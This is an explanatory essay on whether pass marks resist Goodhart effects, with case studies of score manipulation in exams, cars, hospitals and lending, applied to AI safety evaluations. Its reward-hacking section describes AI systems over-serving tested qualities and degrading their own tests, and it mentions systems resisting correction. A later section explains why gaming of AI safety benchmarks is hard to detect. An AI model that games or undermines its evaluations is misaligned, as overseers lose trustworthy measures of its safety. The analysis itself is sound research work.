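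### Is a threshold safer than a maximised score?

There is a plausible argument that pass marks suffer less from Goodhart's law than scores that developers try to maximise, because optimisation pressure stops once a system has passed, and less pressure means less distortion.

Optimisation pressure weakens once a system is well past the line, because another point of quality hardly changes its chance of passing. A developer who looks only for a good enough result is *satisficing*, and can stop searching before reaching strange solutions. This might help because, as *Embedded Agency* explains, typical outputs avoid extremal Goodhart, while optimising too hard leads away from the typical.

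A developer just inside the limit can still fail through bad luck, so the pressure to improve the score continues for some way past the line. On a scale with several bands, a developer who reaches Good can start working towards Very Good. Limits also get stricter, as AILuminate's do when its reference system improves, so a developer who had stopped optimising may have to start again.

Some mathematics supports the claim that less pressure means less distortion. A *quantiliser* is a decision rule that ranks ordinary options by score and picks at random from the top fraction *q*, instead of taking the best. This makes no option more than 1/*q* times as likely as before, so rare disasters stay fairly rare when *q* is large. Suppose 1 in 1,000 ordinary versions of a chatbot contains a trick that beats the test. A developer who searches widely and takes the top-scoring version will probably end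 up with the trick, while one who picks at random from the best 10% will get it at most 1% of the time.

A pass mark gives the same protection if the developer picks at random among the versions that pass, where *q* is the share that pass. Raising the pass mark lowers *q* and so reduces the protection. In the table below, the true quality of ordinary versions follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The test measures quality exactly, except that one version in 1,000 has a trick that adds 10 points to its score and nothing to its quality.

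| Pass mark | Versions that pass | Share of passing versions with the trick | Average true quality of passing versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 0.6% | 1.52 |
| 2 | 2.4% | 4.2% | 2.27 |
| 3 | 0.23% | 43% | 1.89 |
| 4 | 0.10% | 97% | 0.13 |

Raising the pass mark from 1 to 2 improves the versions that pass. Raising it to 4 leaves almost nothing but tricks, although the developer has done no more than choose at random among passing versions. (At around 10 the trick alone is no longer enough, and average quality rises again. That recovery would not come if there were always a rarer and larger trick.)

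El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyse how the correlation between measure and goal changes in the general case as optimisation gets stronger. They prove that the result depends on the tail of the discrepancy, meaning how often very large gaps between the two occur. Over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal under a *weak* Goodhart's law and harmful under a *strong* one. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, add a *benign* case, in which the goal has the heavier tail and further optimisation keeps helping. A lenient limit, which reduces the pressure to optimise, therefore prevents harm in the strong case but gives up real safety in the benign case.

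A developer will normally look for the cheapest version that passes. Boyle (2013) tells of a rule that British hospitals should not keep patients on trolleys for more than four hours, which some hospitals met by moving the patients to chairs. He gives no source, so the story is only an illustration, but a numerical example can easily show the same incentive.

Suppose a developer with a true rate of 3.4% can lower its measured rate by up to half a percentage point through gaming, at $10,000 per tenth of a point, while real improvement costs $30,000 per tenth. If a customer pays $40,000 for every tenth off the measured rate, the developer does all the gaming it can and then pays for real improvement as well. If the customer only requires a measured rate of 3%, the developer games four tenths of a point and stops, leaving its true rate at 3.4%. The pass mark therefore leads to slightly less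 gaming than the payment per tenth, but no real improvement. The pass mark compares better for a developer already at 2.5%, which has little reason to game under it but would still profit from gaming under the payment per tenth.

A cut-off therefore resists Goodhart effects only if it is fixed, a good share of ordinary systems can meet it through ordinary work, and no trick takes less effort than that work. When few systems can pass, passing takes nearly as much selection as getting the top score.

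### Formal models of reward hacking and its limits

*Reward hacking* means that an AI system gets high measured scores without doing what its designers wanted. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model it as a problem of divided effort. A system's work has many qualities, the evaluation covers only some of them, and the system has a fixed budget of effort with diminishing returns. If the designers give a quality the weight *w* and the evaluation rewards it with weight *r*, the system acts as though its weights were

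tested quality: λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w*

untested quality: (1 − λ)*w*

Here λ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far the evaluation, rather than the designers' actual goal, drives behaviour.

In a simple example, two hazards are equally important but the test covers only one. Both *w* and *r* are 1, λ is one half, and quality grows with the square root of effort. The designers would want a 50–50 split of effort. The system gives the tested hazard a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 0.5, so its best response is to put 80% of its effort into the tested hazard and 20% into the other.

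Wang and Huang prove that such a shift away from untested qualities always happens under their assumptions. The proof is sound, but they define "reward hacking" broadly. A system that neglects an untested hazard counts as hacking even if it deceives nobody, and most people would call that narrow training. They also assume that work on one hazard doesn't help with the others. They accept that overlap would weaken the effect, but it would eliminate it only if the overlap were complete.

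They also offer an index, the system's weight divided by the designers' weight, to predict which qualities will get too much effort. Their claim that any tested quality with *r* above *w* gets more than its ideal share is less secure. If three qualities are equally important, λ is one half, returns follow the same square root, and the rewards are 1.1, 10 and 0, the first quality gets about 3% of the effort instead of a third, because the second takes nearly all of it.

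Another of their results concerns agents, meaning AI systems that act through software tools. If a fixed share of all pairs of tools interact, the number of qualities to test grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. If every pair interacts, 10 tools give at least 55 qualities and 100 tools give at least 5,050. An evaluator who can run five tests per tool covers at most 91% of the qualities with 10 tools and 10% with 100. The proof that coverage falls towards zero relies on the assumption that a fixed share of pairs interact, but in practice most new tools might interact with only a few others.

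The model contains no threshold, but one is easy to add. Once a system is safely past every line, *r* is effectively zero, the remaining weights are proportional to the designers' own, and further effort is no longer distorted. Just short of a line, *r* is very large. The model therefore supports the case for cut-offs when a system is safely past every line, and the case against them when it is just short of one.

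All of this assumes a fixed test. Wang and Huang call that the *Goodhart regime* and contrast it with a *Campbell regime*, in which the system uses part of its effort to make the test worse, for example by producing work that evaluators find hard to check. Adding tests helps in the Goodhart regime, but in the Campbell regime a capable system might degrade the tests faster than evaluators can improve them. Wang and Huang conjecture that systems move from the first regime to the second at some level of capability, and that just above this level a more capable system may serve its designers less well. They have only a partial argument for the transition and say that neither conjecture is proved.

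Maier, Maier and David (2025) use the results on tails to argue, in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation, such as stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin or restricting what the model can represent. Training never satisfies its objective exactly, because data, computing power and model size are finite, and no objective captures everything the developer wants. Because nobody can write down the true goal, nobody can know the tail of the discrepancy or say in advance where more optimisation begins to do harm.

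The mathematical results behind this argument hold for particular families of distributions. The claim that strong Goodhart is a plausible default for general-purpose AI is a judgement, based on the many ways a system can go wrong without lowering its score. Maier and colleagues also expect continued optimisation to end in loss of control. This depends on the further assumption that capable systems will come to resist correction because resistance helps with almost any goal. Other researchers dispute that this is inevitable.

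The proposal by Maier and colleagues is also hard to apply, because if nobody can locate the breaking point, nobody can tell how large the margin should be, and a developer could call almost any stopping point cautious. Independent checks during training might show quality starting to fall while the score still rises, but those checks are proxies too. A pass mark on a safety benchmark would not impose the limit they want, because it does not restrict how long a developer trains a system or how many versions the developer tries before one passes.

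## Bunching: detecting manipulation at a cut-off

Outsiders can seldom catch one developer gaming a test, because they see the score but not the true quality behind it. With many results, they can look at the whole distribution. If people can control their scores and care which side of a line they fall on, too many results will lie just on the favourable side and too few just on the other. Economists call this pattern *bunching*. A post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog gives two examples: firms that report earnings just below the level where a tax or costly regulation starts, and people who work just under the hours that count as full-time. Tax economists first treated bunching as a technical nuisance, but Emmanuel Saez, Henrik Kleven and others later used it to measure how strongly people respond to a threshold.

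### The bunching estimator

The estimator compares the observed distribution of scores with an estimate of how it would have looked without the threshold. It has four steps:

1. Count the results at each score, or in narrow ranges of scores.
2. Mark out a window around the threshold, wide enough to include every score that people might have changed.
3. Fit a smooth curve to the counts outside the window and extend it across the window. This curve is the *counterfactual*.
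4. Add up the shortage on the unfavourable side (the *missing mass*) and the surplus on the favourable side (the *excess mass*).

Suppose thousands of pupils take an exam with a pass mark of 65, and teachers might raise scores of 60 or more. Outside the range from 60 to 65, the number of pupils at each score lies close to a straight line that rises by four pupils per point.

| Score | Pupils predicted by the line | Pupils observed | Difference |
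|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 200 | 165 | −35 |
| 61 | 204 | 154 | −50 |
| 62 | 208 | 134 | −74 |
| 63 | 212 | 114 | −98 |
| 64 | 216 | 93 | −123 |
| 65 | 220 | 640 | +420 |

The missing mass is 380 pupils and the excess mass is 420. If teachers did nothing except raise failing scores to 65, the two numbers differ only by chance, and their average of 400 is the best estimate of how many scores the teachers raised. The line predicts 1,040 pupils scoring from 60 to 64, so teachers raised about 38% of the scores that would have fallen just short.

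The match between the two numbers is also a check for missing results. A shortage below the line with no surplus above it would probably mean that some results had disappeared, perhaps because people who failed didn't report them.

Manipulated results distort the fitted curve if the window is too narrow, but the analyst has to guess the shape of the distribution over a long stretch if it is too wide. For notches, Kleven and Mazhar Waseem move the far edge of the window outwards until the missing mass equals the excess mass. The analyst can then no longer compare the two as a check, since they match by construction.

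Bunching is easier to interpret at a notch than at a kink. Hardly anyone gains by stopping just on the wrong side of a notch, so manipulation leaves a visible gap there. A kink leaves no such gap, and a natural hump in the distribution can look the same as a response to the incentive. The same data can therefore fit a weak or a strong response, depending on how much of the hump the analyst assumes is natural.

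### Density tests

In 2008 the economist Justin McCrary proposed a test for whether the distribution jumps at the threshold. The analyst draws a histogram with narrow bars, fits one smooth line to the bars below the threshold and another to the bars above it, and gives most weight to the bars nearest the threshold. The test statistic compares the heights at which the two lines meet the threshold:

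θ = ln(height from above) − ln(height from below)

Without manipulation, θ should be close to zero. If the lines meet the cut-off at 220 and 110 pupils per point, θ is ln 2, or 0.69. The analyst divides θ by its standard error. A ratio above about 2 or below about −2 would rarely occur by chance.

McCrary's test requires the analyst to choose the width of the bars. A later test by Cattaneo, Jansson and Ma avoids this by using the cumulative share of results below each score. Frandsen adapted McCrary's test to scores that take only a few values, such as whole marks, where the original can report a jump that isn't there.

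A density test needs no window, but it doesn't estimate how many results people moved. It can also miss manipulation if about as many people push results down across the cut-off as up.

### Teachers and the pass mark in New York

*The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, 2019) studied the Regents examinations, which high school pupils in New York had to pass in five core subjects to graduate. The exams were scored from 0 to 100, with important cut-offs at 55 and 65. Teachers at the pupil's own school graded the papers, including the essays, and had to re-score maths and science papers that first scored between 60 and 64.

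Because of these rules, Dee and colleagues could set the window before looking at the data. They used about 1.63 million exams from 2004 to 2010 and took two steps to avoid counting bunching that had an innocent cause. They counted only each pupil's first attempt in a subject, since pupils who fail tend to retake an exam until they pass. They also corrected for the conversion of raw marks into final scores. On one science paper, two raw marks both became a 77, so 1,820 pupils scored 77 while only about 915 scored 76 or 78. An analyst who didn't know about the conversion could have mistaken that spike for cheating.

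After these corrections, Dee and colleagues estimated that teachers had inflated about 6% of all exams, and 44% of those that would otherwise have fallen just short of a cut-off. If teachers had only been correcting grading errors when they scored papers again, they would have lowered some scores too, and the raised scores would not have stopped so often at exactly the pass mark. Tests for younger pupils in the city also had important cut-offs, but the state graded those papers centrally, and their scores showed no jump.

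The evidence doesn't suggest that teachers inflated scores because of pressure on schools. They inflated 60% of near misses in 2001 and 2002, before schools faced the new accountability systems, and 42% in 2008 to 2010, after the systems were in place. In a randomised experiment that paid schools for results, the rate was 41% in the schools that could earn a bonus and 44% in the others. Dee and colleagues think that many teachers wanted to spare pupils the consequences of narrowly failing. An evaluator who knows which developer's system is one violation over the limit could feel the same sympathy, even with no financial incentive.

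The manipulation ended in stages. In February 2011 the *Wall Street Journal* published an exposé, and in May the state's Board of Regents banned re-scoring papers just below the pass mark. In 2012 some schools joined a pilot in which teachers from other schools graded the papers at central sites, and by June 2013 all the city's high schools used central grading.

| Exams in June | Near misses inflated, pilot schools | Near misses inflated, other schools |
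|---|---|---|
| 2010, old rules | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| 2011, re-scoring banned | 17.2% | 13.0% |
| 2012, central grading in pilot schools only | 0.4% | 12.3% |
| 2013, central grading everywhere | about none | about none |

The ban removed most of the manipulation, and the pilot schools' results in 2012 suggest that central grading removed the rest. Nobody knows whether central grading would have worked on its own, because no school tried it without the ban.

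Score inflation helped some pupils and harmed others. It raised a pupil's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points, but lowered the chance of taking the courses for a more advanced diploma by about 10 points. After the reforms, most pupils who narrowly failed studied again and retook the exam, and some scored well above the pass mark. Pupils whose teachers had raised their scores to a pass had missed that second round of study.

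A bunching analysis can miss other responses to a pass mark. Teachers may spend more time with pupils near the pass mark, but they can't make a pupil score exactly 65, so the extra learning spreads over a range of scores and need not leave a spike. Neal and Schanzenbach found this shift in teaching in Chicago by comparing how much pupils of different abilities improved, though their evidence on the strongest pupils was mixed.

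### Car makers and fuel economy

Bunching can occur without false scores. *Car notches* (Sallee and Slemrod, 2012) studies the US Gas Guzzler Tax, which depends on a car's rating in miles per gallon. The tax is $4,500 on a car rated at 14.5 and $5,400 on one rated at 14.4, although their fuel use differs by less than five gallons over 10,000 miles.

From 1991 to 2009 the tax changed at every rating that ended in .5. Sallee and Slemrod pooled all these notches and found 150 taxed models with ratings that ended in .5, against 99 that ended in .4. If both endings were equally likely, the number of .5 ratings among the 249 models would average 124.5, with a standard deviation of

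√(249 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 7.89

The observed 150 is 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and the probability of a result at least that high is about 0.0007. Fitting a curve to the rest of the distribution hardly changed the answer.

Sallee and Slemrod also looked for the same pattern in vehicles the tax doesn't affect. Cars too efficient to owe the tax showed no bunching at .5, and neither did light trucks, which are exempt. This makes it unlikely that a quirk of engineering or the test produced the spike. Models with higher sales were also more likely to be on the favourable side of a notch, as one would expect if adjusting a design costs about the same regardless of how many cars are sold.

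Car makers can make late adjustments such as low-friction lubricants, different tyres or a small spoiler, and most of these save some fuel. By the definition used for safety scores, they count as improvement, not gaming, though the improvement is tiny compared with the tax it avoids. Sallee and Slemrod estimated that such adjustments around the notches cost more overall than the fuel savings were worth to society. Retesting until a car gets a lucky result helps car makers less, because US rules require them to report every valid test and average the results.

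Researchers found bunching even where no money depended directly on the cut-off. The window sticker on a new American car rounds fuel economy to a whole number, so 29.49 appears as 29 and 29.50 as 30. Car makers adjusted ratings to get the higher number. Buyers' reactions to a coarse label can evidently create a notch without any tax or rule.

### The four-hour limit in English hospitals

In Boyle's story about hospital trolleys, a time limit led to nothing except gaming. A similar limit in English emergency departments had much better results. From 2004, a rule required them to admit to a ward, discharge or transfer 98% of patients within four hours of arrival. The required share fell to 95% in late 2010. By 2011 a hospital that missed the weekly target had to pay about $300 for each late patient, more than twice the average payment it received for treating a patient, and managers could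 lose their jobs.

*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023) found that the limit distorted doctors' decisions and probably saved lives. In an earlier version of the paper, they analysed 24.7 million visits to 184 departments between April 2011 and March 2013, and found a very large spike in departures just before 240 minutes. They used Kleven and Waseem's procedure to set the window at 180 to 400 minutes. Patients in this window left 21 minutes sooner on average than in the counterfactual. Those who would have stayed beyond four hours without the limit, but left earlier because of it, left 59 minutes sooner.

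Staff could have produced the spike by recording false times. People who invent times tend to favour certain final digits, so Gruber and colleagues checked how often each one appeared. They concluded that staff had miscoded fewer than 1% of the records.

Measuring the effect on deaths was harder, because patients who wait longer are usually sicker. When the limit moves some of them to before the four-hour mark, the death rate there rises even if the limit harms nobody. Gruber and colleagues therefore worked out what the death rate would be if only the mix of patients had changed. Suppose 70% of those who leave between three and four hours would have left then anyway, with a 2.5% risk of death, and the other 30% would have stayed longer, with a 3.5% risk. The expected rate is

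0.7 × 2.5% + 0.3 × 3.5% = 2.8%

If the observed rate is 2.4%, the limit has lowered it by 0.4 percentage points, or about 14%. These inputs are invented, but the study found about the same reduction in deaths within 30 days. A year after the visit, the reduction was about 3%.

This calculation assumes that the patients whom staff moved forward were typical of everyone who would have waited as long. To test this, Gruber and colleagues applied the same method to traits that a hospital can't change. They found no difference in age or arrival by ambulance, but small differences in sex and previous illness. Patients moved forward had been somewhat sicker in the past. If this affected the estimated benefit, it would make the estimate too small.

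The limit also led hospitals to admit an extra 4.6 patients per hundred. These admissions seem to have been made largely to meet the limit, since there was no clear increase in inpatient procedures or length of stay. Total costs over 30 days rose by about 5%.

Gruber and colleagues attribute the lower mortality to shorter waits. Deaths fell most among patients with severe diagnoses, whose waits had also fallen most. When wards were full, hospitals made fewer extra admissions, but the effect on deaths was about the same. A VoxEU column on the study cautions that this evidence about the mechanism is not causal. It fits with later research on more than five million patients in England, reported in HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission face increased mortality risk*, which found one extra death for every 82 patients admitted six to eight hours after arrival.

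The spike at four hours therefore shows that staff responded to the limit, but not whether patients gained or lost. Gruber and colleagues could answer that only because they had death records, which measure something the limit did not directly reward. If chatbots' scores bunched just inside a safety limit, an evaluator would need similar independent evidence, such as records of harm in real use.

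### Why the method rarely suits AI evaluations

AI safety evaluations produce few results. AILuminate's first English results covered only fifteen systems. Suppose, generously, that twelve systems land close to one cut-off, and that each is equally likely to fall on either side if there is no gaming. An analyst who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm would need at least ten of the twelve on the favourable side to report gaming, since nine or more would land there by chance 7% of the time.

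Suppose that developers push 40% of the near misses over the cut-off, almost as many as the New York teachers did. The share of results on the favourable side rises from 50% to 70%, but the analyst would see ten or more results there only about a quarter of the time. With 249 results, as in the study of cars, the analyst would almost certainly detect the same amount of gaming.

An evaluator could pool thresholds, as Sallee and Slemrod did, and measure how far each result is from its nearest cut-off. Fifteen systems graded on twelve hazards would give 180 results. But many of these would be far from any cut-off, and they wouldn't be independent, because one round of training can change a system's results on all twelve hazards.

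Results from other tests are also hard to add, because a violation rate of 3% on one set of prompts isn't equivalent to 3% on another. AILuminate's own limits move when the reference system changes, so the analyst would have to know which limit applied on the day of each test.

The counterfactual, meaning the distribution of scores expected without manipulation, is also doubtful. Half a million pupils produce a fairly smooth distribution, but a few companies release AI models in families that share data and training methods, so the models' scores may form clusters with gaps between them even if nobody manipulates them. Where publication is voluntary, developers may also withhold failing results, which would leave a shortage of published scores below the cut-off whether or not anyone manipulated a score.

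A smooth distribution would not show that developers were honest, either. Bunching requires fairly precise control over the final score, which developers don't have when the prompts are hidden and the test has error. If a developer uses a filter to lower its long-run measured rate from 3.4% to 2.9%, its result on a test with 1,000 prompts will still usually fall between about 1.9% and 3.9%. If many developers did this, the whole distribution would shift, without a spike at 3%. Bunching is more likely when someone acts after seeing the score, for example when a developer repeats the test until it passes or an evaluator rechecks only the systems that narrowly failed.

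Developers can control how much computing power they use in training much more precisely than they can control a test score, so legal limits on computing power suit the method better in that respect. The analyst would still need accurate figures for many models. If outsiders have to estimate the computing power and are often wrong by 30%, they won't be able to see a cluster of models 5% below the limit.

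## Credit scorecards: manipulated inputs and decaying models

Lenders have relied on thresholds for decades, and they find out fairly soon whether a score was right, because borrowers either repay or default. Researchers can therefore check whether loans that barely passed were as safe as their scores implied. At one European bank, researchers could also see every attempt staff made to get a loan past the threshold, which they could not have seen from final scores alone.

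### How a scorecard works

A credit scorecard turns facts about a borrower into an estimate of the chance of default. To build one, a lender takes past loans with known outcomes and divides each borrower attribute, such as income or debt, into bins. It then assigns points to each bin according to how well the borrowers in it repaid.

Suppose borrowers with debts of €15,000 or more repaid at odds of 12 to 1 (twelve repaid for each one who defaulted), while otherwise similar borrowers with debts from €5,000 to €14,999 repaid at 24 to 1. If the lender makes 20 points represent a doubling of the odds, the second group gets 20 more points than the first. Real borrowers differ in many ways, so lenders usually estimate all the points together by logistic regression, a statistical method that finds the values that best fit past defaults.

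The result might look like this invented scorecard:

| Attribute | Bin | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Existing debts | under €5,000 | 80 |
| | €5,000 to €14,999 | 65 |
| | €15,000 or more | 45 |
| Monthly income | under €1,500 | 40 |
| | €1,500 to €2,499 | 55 |
| | €2,500 or more | 75 |
| Missed payments in two years | none | 85 |
| | one | 60 |
| | two or more | 30 |

If a total of 200 points stands for odds of 20 to 1, then

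chance of default = 1 ÷ (1 + 20 × 2^((points − 200)/20))

The lender accepts anyone with at least 200 points. An applicant with debts of €15,500, an income of €1,900 and no missed payments gets 185 points, which corresponds to a 7.8% chance of default, and is rejected. With debts of €14,500, the same applicant gets 205 points, which corresponds to a 4.0% chance of default, and receives the loan.

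The scorecard's total is the underlying score, and the borrower's real chance of repaying is the true quality. Bins make the scorecard easy to read, but each edge between bins is a small threshold. Anyone who finds the edges can move the total a lot by changing one input slightly.

The European bank used a formula of the same kind. It added up five part-scores: an external credit score, a score for traits such as age, a score for activity in the customer's account, a score for earlier loans, and a financial score based on income, costs, assets and debts. It then sorted the estimated chances of default into 24 ratings, from 1 (best) to 24 (worst).

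### Loan officers and repeated scoring

Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, studied 242,011 applications for consumer loans at this bank between May 2008 and June 2010. An officer typed in the applicant's details and asked the system for a rating. If the rating was worse than the cut-off, the system rejected the application, and the officer could not overrule it. But the officer could change the details and request a new rating. The 5,634 officers in the study ran 442,255 scoring trials, or 1.83 per application.

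Loan officers could earn a bonus of up to a quarter of their salary, based on how much they lent and on what terms, not on whether borrowers repaid. The average fee for a successful loan was about 20 times the extra fee for a rating one step better, so an officer gained far more by getting a loan past the cutoff than by improving the rating of one that had already passed. The bank also ranked its officers at least once a week.

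The bank's official records included only the last trial for each application. One risk-management system stored every trial, but officers generally didn't know this, and the bank had rarely used the data.

On 1 January 2009, worried about the economy, the bank moved the cut-off from rating 14 to the stricter rating 11. It left the officers' sales targets unchanged. If officers were retrying in order to pass, the extra trials should have moved to the new line, and they did:

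| First rating | Average trials with the cut-off at 14 | Average trials with the cut-off at 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| 11 | 1.81 | 1.93 |
| 12 | 1.93 | 2.76 |
| 13 | 2.04 | 2.68 |
| 14 | 2.09 | 2.58 |
| 15 | 3.23 | 2.73 |
| 16 | 2.96 | 2.64 |

The number of trials jumped between ratings 14 and 15 under the old rule, and between 11 and 12 under the new one. After the change, officers tried less hard with applications rated 15 and 16, which were now further from passing. A density test on the first ratings showed no jump at either cut-off, as expected if officers started adjusting the details only after seeing a rejection.

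About 35,400 applications failed on the first trial, and 15.8% of these, or roughly 5,600, had passed by the last. Officers achieved this almost entirely by improving the financial score, the part they could most easily alter. In the applications that failed at first, recorded assets rose from 41% of recorded debts on the first trial to 58% on the last. The external score and the scores for account history and earlier loans hardly changed.

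One application for a €4,000 loan on the afternoon of 4 May 2009 shows how an officer could do it:

| Time | Recorded debts | Recorded monthly income | Rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4:03:24 | €23,000 | €1,900 | 12 | system rejects |
| 4:14:28 | €23,000 | €1,950 | 12 | system rejects |
| 4:15:00 | €10,000 | €1,950 | 11 | passes, but officer rejects |
| 4:15:31 | €19,000 | €1,950 | 12 | system rejects |
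| 4:16:23 | €10,000 | €1,950 | 11 | officer books the loan |

The officer first raised the income by €50, but the application still didn't pass. Cutting the debts by €13,000, to €10,000, was enough, but the officer then turned the loan down and entered €19,000, perhaps to see whether a smaller cut would do. When the system rejected that figure, the officer went back to €10,000. An honest correction could explain one change, but it could hardly explain returning to €10,000 less than a minute after entering €19,000. The official records contained only the last row, an ordinary loan to a customer who owed €10,000.

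The bank's formula always gave the same rating for the same details, so an officer could not pass by luck, as a developer can by taking the best of five test results. Instead, the officer learned something from each rejection about which details would pass.

### Whether the extra trials hid extra risk

Most retries may have been innocent, since people do mistype figures and customers do remember a payslip late. Berg and colleagues reasoned that honest corrections would not make loans riskier than their final ratings implied, whereas manipulation would. They compared the shares of loans that defaulted within twelve months:

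| Cut-off | Final rating | Defaults after one or two trials | Defaults after more than two trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 12 | 5.2% | 5.7% |
| 14 | 13 | 7.8% | 6.3% |
| 14 | 14 | 7.1% | 12.1% |
| 11 | 9 | 2.8% | 2.6% |
| 11 | 10 | 3.9% | 4.3% |
| 11 | 11 | 7.8% | 10.1% |

Only the two differences at the cut-off are too large to put down to chance. At rating 11, loans with many trials defaulted significantly more often than the others only after 11 became the last rating to pass, not when it was safely inside the old limit.

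Across all loans, 1.63 more trials (one standard deviation) were associated with a default rate 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points higher, holding the borrower's final rating and other traits constant. Berg and colleagues put the relative increase at 10–15% in their introduction and at 12–16% in a later calculation based on an average default rate of 2.49%.

The extra trials were not assigned at random, so untidy applications might need more trials and also be riskier for some other reason. But that would not explain why the extra risk appeared only at the cutoff. Two other results point to manipulation. Loans defaulted more often when officers had spent less time on each trial, and when they had reduced the recorded debts or costs. Increases in recorded income or assets had no clear effect. An officer needs a document to support a higher income but not to leave out a debt, and the bank's random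 checks of paperwork were less likely to reveal an omission.

*Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), the peer-reviewed version, keeps the main finding and describes the sample as almost a quarter of a million applications. It reports that manipulation was widespread among officers and cut the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. It also finds that poor performers manipulated more towards the end of the year. The 2013 version had a related but weaker result. Officers with little recent success used more trials, but the pattern vanished in comparisons of the same officer across different periods.

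The bank no longer let its officers decide, but it still let them supply the inputs and paid them for the outcome. Berg and colleagues conclude that banks must either correct such incentives or have reliable ways to detect false entries. A log of every attempt, like the one this bank happened to keep, is one way to detect them.

### The dispute over a credit score of 620

A cut-off can also change how carefully people examine the cases on each side of it. For example, economists agree that American mortgage lenders treated borrowers differently on either side of a credit score of 620, but they disagree about why.

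The FICO score, calculated with a formula from the Fair Isaac Corporation, ranks people by their chance of missing a payment or having a worse credit problem within two years. It uses their credit history but not their income or assets. Nearly everyone scores between 500 and 800, and people are spread smoothly across the scale, so those at 619 and 620 should be almost equally risky.

Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2008), in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, examined more than a million securitised home loans from 2001 to 2006, which lenders had sold to be pooled into securities for investors. Among loans with little documentation of the borrower's income or assets, more than twice as many were just above a credit score of 620 as just below it. Those just above 620 also defaulted more often, although their borrowers had slightly better scores. The difference was 10–25% of the average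 default rate, which was about 5%.

Keys and colleagues blamed securitisation. In their account, investors preferred, as a rule of thumb, loans to borrowers with credit scores of 620 or more, which made those loans easier to sell. A lender who expects to sell a loan will not bear the loss if the borrower defaults, and so has less reason to check things investors cannot see, such as whether the borrower's job is secure. With fully documented loans, where such checks add less, the number of loans doubled at a different cut-off of 600, but defaults did not rise significantly.

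Bubb and Kaufman (2009), in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, proposed that the line came from lenders' own screening. In their model, a fraction *x* of the borrowers with a given score would repay. A closer investigation costs *c* per applicant and catches a future defaulter with probability *s*. If a default loses the whole loan, and the loan is one unit of money, investigating is worthwhile when

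(1 − *x*) · *s* > *c*

which means that *x* must be below 1 − *c*/*s*. If *c* is 0.04 and *s* is 0.4, lenders investigate only borrowers whose chance of repaying is below 90%. Just above that line, 10% of loans default. Just below it, the lender has removed 40% of the future defaulters, and the default rate among the remaining loans is 0.06/0.96, or 6.25%. Defaults therefore jump at the line even if the lender never sells a loan.

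The model explains the direction of the jumps better than their size. Bubb and Kaufman found about 57% more loans just above 620 than just below, and the loans just above defaulted at a rate about two percentage points higher. If screening below 620 had removed only future defaulters, it could have produced that gap by removing about 2.4% of the loans. The closer review must also have turned away or discouraged many people who would have repaid.

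There is good evidence that lenders had such a rule. In the 2011 version of the paper, Bubb and Kaufman trace the rule to Freddie Mac, which together with Fannie Mae buys a large share of American mortgages. In 1995 Freddie Mac told lenders to give borrowers above 660 a basic review, those between 620 and 660 a comprehensive one, and those below 620 a particularly detailed one. It did not refuse to buy loans below 620. The two companies also built the cut-offs into software that most lenders used. The software was more likely to refer an application to a person at 619 than at 620. That review could take days, while an automated approval could take 15 minutes.

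### What separates the two explanations

If easier sales caused the lax screening, the chance that a lender sells a loan must rise at 620. Keys and colleagues could not show this at first, because their main data contained only loans that lenders had sold. The number of sold loans can double without that chance changing. If lenders grant 200 loans at 619 and sell 180, then grant 400 at 620 and sell 360, they sell 90% at both scores.

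Bubb and Kaufman used data that covered about 60% of outstanding American mortgages and included loans that lenders had kept. The table gives their 2009 estimates of the change at 620, in percentage points:

| Type of loan | Change in default rate | Change in share sold |
|---|---|---|
| Small enough for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy | +2.1 | +0.4 |
| Too large for them to buy | +2.8 (could be chance) | +4.7 |
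| Little documentation | +5.9 | −1.4 |

Keys and colleagues had built their case on loans with little documentation. These loans had the largest jump in defaults but no rise in the share sold. For the large loans, the share sold jumped in the 2009 version but not in the 2011 version, so the estimate for that market seems fragile.

Lending patterns also suggest that loan sales did not drive the 620 rule. The number of loans rose by about 73% at 620 among the quarter of lenders least likely to sell their loans, compared with about 30% in each of the other three groups. If sales drove the rule, the jump should have been largest among the lenders who sold most. The jump also continued in 2008 and 2009, after the market for private securities had shut down.

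Keys and colleagues also tested their theory using new laws against abusive lending in Georgia and New Jersey, which they argued made loans harder to sell. The gap in the number of loans at 620 shrank while the states enforced the laws and returned after their repeal, and they report the same pattern for defaults. Bubb and Kaufman object that the laws also restricted risky lending directly, so defaults could change under either theory. They also found no effect of the laws on the share of loans sold.

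Keys and colleagues replied that private buyers formed one market and Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac another, and that pooling the two hides a jump among private buyers. In a companion paper, Bubb and Kaufman (2011) answered that the markets were not separate, because at least 18% of the loans in their main sample had belonged to both kinds of buyer at different times. They also objected to singling out loans with little documentation, because deciding how much paperwork to demand is part of how a lender screens.

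Bubb and Kaufman have the better evidence on the origin of the 620 line, but selling loans may still have affected how careful lenders were. *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (Keys, Seru and Vig, 2012) used data that included loans held by banks and still found an effect on risky loans with little documentation, through both the share of loans that lenders sold and the time they took to sell them. *Securitization and moral hazard* (Bubb and Kaufman, 2014) claims only that credit-score cut-offs cannot be used to measure that effect.

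Both sides accept that lenders checked loans above the line less carefully, and that as a result loans just above it were riskier than those just below. If a company inspects every chatbot graded Fair but buys those graded Good without inspecting them, the worst of its Good chatbots might likewise cause more trouble than the best of the Fair ones it approved.

### A model that stopped predicting

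At the European bank, officers entered false figures. A score can also lose its meaning when every figure is true, if people stop doing useful work that the score never recorded. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) found evidence of this in American subprime mortgages, which are loans to riskier borrowers.

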